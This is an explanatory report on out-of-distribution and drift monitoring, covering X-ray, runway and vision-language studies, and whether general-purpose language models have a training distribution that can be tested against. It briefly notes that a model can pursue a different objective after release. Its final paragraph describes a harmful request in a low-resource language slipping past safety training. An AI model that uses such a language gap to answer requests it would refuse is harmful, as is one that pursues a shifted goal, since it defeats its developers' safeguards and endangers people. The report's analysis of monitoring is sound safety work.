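# Out-of-distribution monitoring for general-purpose AI models: whether it is meaningful and what can replace it

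## What it means to monitor a model against its training data

In out-of-distribution monitoring, the operator of a deployed machine learning model compares incoming inputs with the model's training data. The operator treats a mismatch as a warning that the model's answers may no longer be reliable. Engineers developed this safety practice for models with one narrow task and a dataset they could inspect, such as systems that read X-rays, recognise road signs or find a runway in a camera image. General-purpose models, such as large language models, learn from broad data and serve many tasks that their developers never listed in advance. Whether the practice still makes sense for these models depends on its original assumptions, which are easiest to see in a medical case.

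### A classifier changes hospitals

Suppose a hospital's engineers build a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They feed it thousands of past images, each labeled with the radiologist's finding, and adjust the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. They then test the network on images they had held back. Later, a second hospital with a different scanner installs the same network.

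Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks across hospitals using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. (AUROC is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A network trained at Mount Sinai had a larger drop, from 0.802 there to 0.717 at NIH. Neither network did significantly worse at a third site, in Indiana, but that site had only 39 pneumonia cases, which may be too few to reveal a modest drop.

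A model's training distribution is the statistical source that its training examples are assumed to come from. For the NIH network, that source is the patients, machines and working habits of one institution, treated as a process that could go on producing images indefinitely. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than a stated reference distribution, so a Mount Sinai image is OOD relative to NIH but not relative to Mount Sinai. In this case the difference was easy to detect. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One of its clues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

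Specialists classify such changes by which part of the data differs. Under covariate shift, the mix of input images, p(x), changes, but the relation between an image and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. The images may look different, but the correct label for one that shows pneumonia is still pneumonia. The move from NIH to Mount Sinai was not a clean example of covariate shift, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. The researchers attributed the gap to sicker patients and looser labelling.

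Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, came closer to the pure case. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one scanner manufacturer and tested them on X-rays from another, after matching the two groups for disease status and age. Performance dropped substantially when classifiers were moved to Philips images, but improved when they were moved from Philips images to those from another manufacturer, IDC. Both sets of test images were OOD relative to the training images, so knowing that the images were OOD was not enough to predict whether performance would improve or worsen.

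A model can also still rank cases well but fail in use because the cut-off above which it reports a finding no longer fits. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested an NIH-trained network on Stanford images. The share of edema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although it still ranked edema images well. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports the opposite error in breast screening, where cut-offs chosen on GE machines raised the false-positive rates of three AI systems on Philips images by between 63% and 442%.

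In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model has never seen, so none of the answers available to it can be right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) provides an example from radiology. It covers 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in 2020. The classifier used in the study could report 14 findings, but COVID-19 was not among them. This case is less clear-cut than the airplane, because the classifier could still correctly report the lung changes that COVID-19 produces.

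### One strange input, or a stream that has moved

Monitoring can mean two different tasks. The first is deciding whether to trust the model's answer to a single input. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) describes this as giving each input a score and discarding the prediction if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The second is comparing a window of recent inputs with a reference set (a sample that represents normal operation) and testing whether both could have come from the same source. A change over time in the inputs as a group, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, is called drift.

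A monitor that catches unusual individual inputs can miss a shift across the whole group, and vice versa. Kore and colleagues simulated drift by raising the proportion of men among the patients. A monitor that examined images one at a time would have had nothing to flag, because no single X-ray of a man is unusual. The shift shows only in the aggregate, and only with enough data. With 500 images per sample, their test came nowhere near statistical significance by the usual standard; with 4,000, it reached it once the increase was 40%. A large radiology provider may need days to take 4,000 chest X-rays, and a small one may need months. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore treats finding the smallest sufficient window as part of the problem. Conversely, one X-ray of a foot among 4,000 chest X-rays barely changes the group statistics, but a monitor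 that checks individual inputs should stop it.

Some drift does not change the inputs. If radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the correct labels change but the images do not. Inputs can also drift while performance holds steady. When COVID-19 reached the Ontario hospitals, Kore and colleagues' drift test raised an alarm, with some delay, but the classifier's average AUROC over its 14 findings stayed roughly level.

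Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed an extreme case of this. They altered the internal activations of two chest X-ray networks only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A drift monitor on the activations raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs never did. The two networks were mediocre and fell below the study's quality threshold, but this result rests on linear algebra and would hold for good networks too.

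### Why engineers adopted the idea

Developers usually estimate how often a model will make errors by testing it on data held back from training. This estimate is sound if future inputs come from the same source as the held-back data, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the "closed-world assumption". When the assumption fails, the measured error rate no longer tells the operator how often the model will be wrong in use. Measuring it again requires correct labels, which in a working hospital arrive late or not at all. Operators can monitor the inputs instead, because these are available immediately and can be checked without labels.

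In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated this statistical caveat as a safety problem. Their main concern was that models would perform badly on unfamiliar data with high confidence, so that nobody would check. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do this with noisy ones. They wanted models to perform well often on a new distribution, and to recognise when they were performing badly. Most machine-learning systems, they wrote, come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which good performance follows only if the training and test distributions are identical. The two distributions are rarely identical, and it is hard to check whether they are.

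They also reviewed a mathematical remedy. Let p be the training distribution and q the new one. If the change is pure covariate shift, meaning p(y|x) has not changed, one can estimate the error rate under q without new labels by giving each labelled training example the weight q(x)/p(x) and averaging the weighted errors. For example, an X-ray of a kind twice as common at the new hospital counts double. But the method needs good models of both p and q, and when the two are far apart, a handful of examples receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. The assumption that p(y|x) has not changed also can't be tested without labels, because it concerns the labels themselves. Detection looked attractive because a monitor that only flags inputs that look too novel requires less, though it also provides much less information.

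Statisticians had worked on outliers for decades, but deep networks had no standard test for them until Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed one in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the test flags an input as suspect if the highest probability is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

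The top probability was a poor direct measure of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. It worked better for ranking inputs. For a classifier of small photographs, it ranked familiar images above pictures from an unrelated collection of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The result depended heavily on how much the new material differed from the training data. For a grammatical tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against weblogs, whose prose is closer to newspaper style.

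Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting whether a model will get an input wrong and detecting whether the input comes from a different distribution as separate problems, but used the same score for both. Much of the later work focused on detecting inputs from a different distribution, in the hope that this would also predict errors.

### Three things to compare an input with

A monitor needs a reference to compare inputs with, which can be the system's operational design domain (ODD), the model's training data, or the model's own competence. The ODD is the written set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as daylight or a particular road network. OOD monitoring proper uses the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses competence. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model answers correctly,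 and calls everything else out-of-model-scope (OMS). An input the model gets wrong is therefore OMS even if it resembles the training data, and the same input may be in scope for a different model.

Road signs show how the ODD, the coverage of the training data and what the model has learned can differ. Hodge and colleagues imagine a sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese road sign lies outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered by the data. The detector may also miss a sign that is well represented in the training images, because of the weights training happened to settle on. Checking the sign against the ODD or the dataset would not reveal that problem.

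Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should detect whether a model is competent on a given input, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is only a proxy for this. The proxy errs in both directions, since models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and sometimes fail on familiar ones. The boundary of OOD is also vague. When they brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but nothing in the data determines at which step the photographs became OOD. Competence is more sharply defined, but checking it requires the correct answer, which the operator doesn't have when the model is in use. A working out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which targets competence directly, therefore has to guess at errors from indirect signs.

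Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built all three monitors for a system that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach cone. The OOD monitor checked four simple properties of the image, such as brightness, against their range in the training set. The OMS monitor looked for unusual values inside the network. The network made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone caught around a fifth of those errors, and the three together caught about half, so they caught mostly different errors. But the combination also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, and these made up 31% of the whole test set. Only 64% of the images in the original training set fell inside the approach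 cone, so the written conditions did not closely match the training data either.

Researchers disagree about the terms. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD" for monitors that look only at inputs, and classify any monitor that reads the model's outputs or internal activations as OMS. By that definition, the 2016 baseline, the founding method of OOD detection, is not an OOD monitor. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a low top probability reflects the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign, not whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

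### From classifiers to general-purpose models

The X-ray network had one dataset, one task and a fixed list of answers, whereas developers train a large language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Post-training then shapes how it responds. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training reinforces those that score well with human raters, another model or an automatic check such as a program's tests. A deployer, often a different company, then adds a prompt with standing instructions and connects tools such as a search engine, whose results become further input to the model.

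It is unclear which of these stages supplies "the training distribution", because the pretraining text, the example requests and the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning are very different bodies of data. Developers disclose little of any of them. Semantic shift requires a list of known classes, and a model that writes free text has none. The stakes are also higher for a general-purpose model, which may pursue the wrong objective after release, than for an X-ray classifier, which can only misread an image from a new scanner. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes the loss of a capability under distribution shift from the loss of an objective, where a system that competently pursued its developers' aims in training competently pursues something else after release.

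An operator of a general-purpose model has the same three candidates for a reference as an operator of a classifier: the documented conditions, the model's training data, and what the model can actually do. Which of them remain usable, and in what form?

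## How the classical procedure works when the training data are known

Operators who have the training data, a fixed list of classes and labelled test cases can run the classical procedure in full. They keep a reference set, choose a score, set a threshold and decide what to do when an input's score crosses it. No general-purpose model offers all of these conditions, so the weaknesses that appear even under them matter for the rest of this report.

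### The reference set

The reference set normally comes from the training data, but engineers hold some of that data back from training. A network is usually more confident on images it was trained on than on new ones from the same source, so a threshold fitted only to training images would flag too many ordinary inputs. The held-back data must also be properly separate from the rest. When Dario and colleagues built their monitors for runway images, they assigned whole runways to either training or validation, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked information between the two sets.

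It can also help to leave some training examples out of the reference set. Guérin and colleagues used a network that misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Such images are poor examples of normal operation if the monitor is meant to catch mistakes. The researchers removed them from the reference set of a simple monitor, which draws boxes around the network's internal activations for the training images and rejects any input whose activations fall outside them. A few outliers can make a box much larger. With the misclassified images removed, the monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and its precision (the share of rejected inputs that the network had misclassified) stayed at about 68%.

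### Scores for single inputs

Most scores come from inside the classifier. Near the end of its computation, the network has reduced an input x to a list of numbers, its features. It then turns these into one raw score f(c), or logit, for each class c. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(c|x) = exp f(c) / Σ exp f(k), summing over all classes k

The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these probabilities:

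MSP(x) = max p(c|x), over all classes c

A low MSP marks the input as suspect. The energy score uses the logits directly, and here a high value is suspect:

E(x) = −log Σ exp f(k), summing over all classes k

MSP and the energy score can disagree because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits 2, 0 and 0, and another image the logits 12, 10 and 10. Both images have an MSP of 0.79, but their energies are −2.2 and −12.2. An operator using the energy score would therefore treat the first image as much less familiar than the second.

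The Mahalanobis distance works on the features h(x) instead. For each class, the engineer computes the mean μ(c) of the training features, and then a covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of that variation:

D(x) = min (h(x) − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ(c)), over all classes c

If the training features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated, a step of 10 adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second.

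*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 40 detection methods on images from classes that the classifier had not learned. The main comparison used four sets of normal data, including CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). "Near" outliers resemble the normal images or are otherwise hard to detect, while "far" outliers, such as handwritten digits or close-ups of textures, are easier. The three scores had the following AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

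| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

No method was best on every collection. The Mahalanobis distance did fairly well with ten classes but was close to guessing on the near outliers for ImageNet. A newer method called ASH, which prunes the network's activations, reached 0.96 on the far outliers for ImageNet but only 0.78 on those for CIFAR-10, well below the 2016 baseline. An operator therefore can't rely on a published ranking of methods to hold on new data.

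### A statistic for drift

To monitor a stream of inputs, the operator needs a number that describes how far the whole group has moved. One simple choice, long familiar in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the reference inputs into groups and records the share p(i) in each, then does the same for a recent window to obtain the shares q(i):

PSI = Σ (q(i) − p(i)) × ln(q(i) / p(i)), summing over all groups i

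No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 calls for no action.

Suppose a hospital groups its X-rays by patient type, and the shares from outpatients, ward patients and intensive-care patients move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 percent. Outpatients contribute 0.022 to the PSI, ward patients nothing and intensive-care patients 0.041, so the total is about 0.063, which is too low to raise an alarm. But if the model errs on 2% of X-rays from outpatients and ward patients and 20% of those from intensive-care patients, its overall error rate has risen from 5.6% to 7.4%, or by about a third.

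The PSI can also rise when the error rate stays the same. If the shares had moved to 30/50/20 instead, the PSI would be about 0.204, twice the alert level, but the error rate would still be 5.6%. The formula has no term for errors, so an operator who does not know the error rate in each group cannot tell from the PSI whether a shift is harmful.

A fixed alert level also doesn't account for sample size. With ten groups and 200 cases in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 when nothing has changed. Statistical tests handle this better. Badea and colleagues, for example, used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which suits images because it needs no ready-made groups. They converted each X-ray into a list of features, averaged the features over 200 reference images and over 200 recent ones, and measured the squared distance between the two averages. Then they randomly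 split the 400 images into two groups 999 times and counted how often the distance was at least as large. If few random splits produce such a distance, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Such a test controls the rate of false alarms about change, but like the PSI, it doesn't measure errors.

### Setting the threshold

The usual rule for single inputs is to set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of normal cases. If an engineer sorts 1,000 held-out normal images from most to least anomalous, the threshold falls after the fiftieth. It therefore flags one normal input in twenty, and where real anomalies are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the true ones.

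Researchers report results at this operating point as FPR@95, but they define it differently. Li and colleagues use it for the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Zhang and colleagues use it for the share of normal inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD ones. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose a threshold without knowing what will go wrong. They combined three image collections, two network designs and four scores into 24 monitors, and tested each against nine threats. Three threats involved new classes, three involved degraded images, and three involved adversarial attacks, which are small malicious changes to an image that make a network fail. They counted a monitor as right when it rejected the network's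 wrong answers and accepted its correct ones.

The 95% rule did worse on both of the study's balanced measures than a threshold that maximised the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct answers accepted. The choice of what to maximise needs care, though, because when the researchers first maximised F1, a standard compromise between precision and the share of errors caught, 116 of 864 thresholds rejected every input.

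Monitors benefited most from having examples of the future threat in their tuning data. A mixture of the eight other threats was no substitute, and an operator who did not know the threat did at least as well by tuning on normal data alone. The researchers acknowledge that developers who had examples of the threat would usually have put them in the training data, and would then have had less need of a monitor.

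### Responding to an alarm

When a monitor flags a single input, the operator can discard the model's answer and use a fallback, such as a radiologist or a pilot. Dario and colleagues measure the effect with three numbers, each a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor let through. The availability cost is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected.

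A drift alarm applies to a whole group of inputs, so it doesn't identify a single answer to discard. Kore and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to collect new labels. If an alarm prompts radiologists to label a fresh sample, the hospital can measure the model's performance and then keep, retrain or withdraw it. If the alarm is false, the radiologists do extra labelling, but the working model stays in service.

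### What feature distance and label uncertainty measure

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and thresholds will not fix the usual methods, because a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart and may not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features the network computed for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

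To test how much a better detector could recover, Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on features from four ImageNet networks, using labelled normal and OOD images. They call it an oracle because no real monitor has examples of the outliers it will meet. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate normal images from the harder outliers. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based method can remove. That goes slightly too far, since a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better. But the oracle had information that operators lack, so the gap is still a serious warning about feature-based methods.

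Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the outliers being detected. The Mahalanobis distance scales every direction by how much normal data vary along it, but only some directions separate any given kind of outlier from normal images. When the researchers kept the directions that worked best for a particular collection of outliers, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the same directions made the detector worse on other collections. An operator would have to know the outliers in advance to choose the right directions. Dang and colleagues had the same difficulty with thresholds.

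MSP and the energy score fail for another reason. Li and colleagues show that uncertainty about which known label fits an image is a poor guide to whether the image came from the training distribution. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's prediction is uncertain. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from outliers was only about 0.6. Networks also gave confident labels to close-ups of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, and the uncertainty scores did little better than chance on these images.

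The researchers measured how often this happens with 14 networks and three collections of outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, MSP also accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average, with results ranging from 45% to 83%. The other uncertainty scores each accepted more than 60% on average.

They found the same pattern with a version of the language model BART that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on text like its training data. The researchers then tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions (the SNLI dataset) and pairs based on Wikipedia questions (QNLI). At the 95% threshold, a detector using the uncertainty scores accepted 95% to 96% of the SNLI pairs, about as many as if it could not tell them from the training data, and 83% to 88% of the QNLI pairs. The SNLI result is not as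 bad as it looks, because SNLI poses the same three-way question as the training data, and BART may well have answered many of the pairs correctly. Accepting such inputs is a mistake if the goal is to notice a new source of text, but it may not be if the goal is to catch wrong answers.

Several popular remedies had limits of their own:

- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train a network to be unsure about a collection of outlier images. In Li and colleagues' tests this improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in altered form, such as noisy photographs. The network had learned to hesitate over images it could otherwise have handled.
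- **An extra class for "anything else".** The researchers trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It went on to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Disagreement among models.** Some methods train several versions of a model, or estimate a range of plausible ones, and flag the inputs on which they disagree. But the versions converge as training data accumulate, so the signal fades even though outliers still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

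Scale helped, but slowly. The largest model in the study was a version of DINOv2, a vision model that Meta pretrained on images from across the internet. On ImageNet and a collection of similar-looking outliers, the oracle still had an error of over 5% with this model's features, and practical methods did worse. At the 95% threshold, the best uncertainty score accepted 45% of those outliers. This result bears most directly on general-purpose models because it shows that broad pretraining reduces the problem but does not remove it.

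### Why a perfect model of the data is not enough

If classifiers learn the wrong things, an engineer could instead train a generative model, which estimates the probability density p(x) of the training data, and flag any input that the model assigns a low density. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, is a score of this kind. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that this method can fail even when the density model is perfect.

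Let the normal data follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the outliers follow N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. Under the true model of the normal data, the density depends only on the distance from zero, so a detector that flags low-density points gives −2 and +2 the same score. But outliers are common around +2 and rare near −2, so one of the two tails it flags contains almost none of them.

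The loss can be calculated exactly. Take a random outlier Y and a random normal point X. The density score ranks them correctly when Y is farther from zero than X, that is, when Y² > X². This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both quantities have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The AUROC is the probability that both are positive or both negative:

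0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

The best possible score is the ratio of the two densities, p(x|outlier)/p(x|normal). In this example the ratio equals exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the best detector ranks points by x. It correctly ranks an outlier Y above a normal point X whenever Y > X, which gives an AUROC of 0.921.

Improving the density model cannot close this gap, because the model is already exact. The operator lacks the density of the outliers. A model that wrongly places the normal data far to the left of zero, at −100 for example, even detects these outliers better than the true one, because its density falls steadily as x grows. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted a density model to the features of an ImageNet network. As they deliberately degraded the density model, its detection of outliers improved at every step.

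Density also depends on details the operator may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures how common each breed is could rate any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, although both animals are normal. Before density is useful, someone has to decide which differences count, and that depends on the monitor's purpose.

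### Detecting errors instead

A safety monitor is meant to stop wrong answers. Guérin and colleagues asked how well a perfect OOD detector would do this. They paired each of two network designs with 27 combinations of normal and OOD images, creating 54 test scenarios. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that rejected all of those and accepted all the normal ones, and count the remaining errors.

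The best results came from scenarios with new classes, where the network can't be right about any OOD image. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on normal images. It missed more in scenarios with degraded images or adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% depends on the mix of images in the tests, and in practice it could be far higher. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 images belong to new classes and that the network misclassifies 8% of the other 990. It then makes about 89 errors, and the perfect OOD detector catches 10 of them.

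Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they detected OOD images, and again by how well they detected errors. The two rankings differed, so a developer who chooses a monitor by its OOD results may not get the one that catches the most errors. The researchers recommend scoring monitors on error detection from the start. This requires no extra labelling during testing, because the correct labels are already available.

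Dario and colleagues did so in their runway study. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway or if its predicted box overlapped the true one by less than 70%, which is a strict standard. The table shows each monitor's results on the 2,212 ordinary test images. The first three columns are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
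|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD (position and attitude) | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD (image properties) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS (internal activations) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected about 41% of all images, but the remaining answers were only slightly more reliable than they were without monitoring. The OOD monitor did hardly better than chance. It rejected about 19% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 3.9%. The OMS monitor caught nearly as many errors while rejecting less than half as many correct answers.

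The order reversed when the researchers damaged the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the runway model failed on 81.6% of images. The OMS monitor caught fewer than 6% of these failures, while the OOD monitor caught all of them. The OOD monitor did so by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the model had handled correctly, but that is a reasonable response to a broken camera. Its rejections were less reasonable in moderate fog, where the model was still right about 74% of the time and the monitor discarded most of the correct answers. Under a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, the model failed on 38.6% of images and the OOD monitor caught fewer than one in six of the failures, presumably because this blur barely changes brightness and the other three properties the monitor checks.

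Simple input checks can therefore help catch gross faults that engineers can anticipate, while the monitor on internal activations did better on ordinary images. For this reason, Dario and colleagues recommend running the input checks first. They also conclude that the combined system rejects too many good images for use in a safety-critical aircraft.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report a much better figure, an AUROC of 0.96, for a monitor of a runway model's internal features. They decomposed the model's activations into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges or threshold markings. They then trained a small classifier to judge from these patterns whether an image was within the model's scope. About 34 of the patterns were enough to reach that AUROC.

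This result is not comparable with the runway table above. For the out-of-scope images, the researchers chose crops that left all four corners of the runway outside the frame, and the classifier had seen examples of such crops in training. The 0.96 therefore measures how well the monitor can tell whether a runway is in view. The study did not test the monitor on the harder cases for a pilot, in which the runway is visible but the model puts it in the wrong place.

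### Evidence from medical imaging

Hospitals provide the best case for monitoring the data as well as the results, because a hospital would want to know that its patients now had a disease the model could not identify. In Kore and colleagues' study, a drift test flagged the arrival of COVID-19 while the classifier's average performance held steady. The test combined the images with the classifier's outputs and needed no diagnoses. It also flagged the end of the first wave.

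Radiologists would have learned nothing new from this alarm, since everyone in medicine knew about the pandemic. An alarm would be more useful for changes that nobody announces. Kore and colleagues simulated such a change by raising the share of patients from particular hospital sites. Performance measures averaged over all 14 findings changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings changed more. An average can hide worse performance on one diagnosis, so a drift alarm gives the hospital a reason to check each diagnosis separately.

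The test was much more sensitive to some changes than to others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the result was significant. The researchers suspected that growth in a rare group is easier to detect, since young adults made up only 6% of patients, but other groups did not fit that pattern and the researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital that installs such a test would not know in advance which changes the test will miss.

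Badea and colleagues took up the question of whether the size of a drift signal predicts the size of the damage. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, using ten types of change such as blur, noise and rotation at three strengths each, and ran them through two public classifiers. A monitor on the internal activations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one on the logits in 52%. For each case the researchers also measured how much the classifier's Brier score had worsened. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.)

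They then tried to predict this damage from the drift signals, testing each prediction on a type of change and a classifier that they had left out of the fitting. The signals from internal activations did no better than guessing the average damage every time. Three signals based on the classifier's outputs did better, and the best was how far the average predicted probability had moved. But when the researchers measured damage as a loss of AUROC instead, a signal from the internal activations predicted it best. A hospital would therefore have to decide whether it cares more about accurate probabilities or about ranking patients correctly before choosing a drift monitor.

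## Whether a general-purpose model has a training distribution one can test against

The classical procedure requires a reference set, which operators of most general-purpose models cannot get because developers seldom release their training data. Even released data are hard to use as a reference set, because they come from several training stages that differ sharply, and the pretraining data are so broad that almost any text resembles something in them.

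### Undisclosed data

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues distinguish three grades of access to a reference distribution. A distribution is fully observable if outsiders can get a representative sample, partially observable if they can get only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if they can get no sample. The grade can differ between stages of the same model's training. A company that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own customer letters has all the data from that stage but perhaps none from the earlier ones.

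Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, rated the openness of 28 families of vision-language models. They judged that the developers of 18 families disclosed their training data well enough for others to check, but none reached the top rating, which requires an entirely open pipeline. Developers sometimes disclosed less about newer versions than older ones. Qwen-VL and DeepSeek-VL received the second-highest rating, but the researchers could not establish whether the training data for their successors, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, included COCO, one of the most widely used collections of labelled photographs.

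Wang and colleagues accept that this limit applies to every detector. They suggest that a system can instead monitor the model's competence by looking for signs that it is handling an input badly, without comparing the input with training data.

### Several training distributions in one model

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives these sizes for the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and mid-training is a shorter stage after the main pretraining run.

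| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

A random sample of 10,000 documents from this collection would include about five from post-training. It would in effect describe only the pretraining data, although post-training strongly affects how the model responds to requests.

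Wang and colleagues therefore define OOD separately for each stage. An input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data distribution in some specified sense. For example, its density may fall below a threshold set for the stage, or it may lie outside the estimated region covered by the stage's data. The input is OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for at least one stage that is "operationally relevant to the task". Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but not from instruction tuning. If the model then fails, it fails at following the instruction, and more knowledge about code would not help.

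Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to forge a prescription, in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers. The pretraining data include newspapers and an encyclopedia in that language, so the model understands the request. The instruction-tuning data contain a handful of examples in the language, and the safety training, which taught the model to refuse such requests, contains none. The request is therefore in-distribution for pretraining, borderline for instruction tuning and OOD for safety training. The model may answer it, although it would have refused in English.

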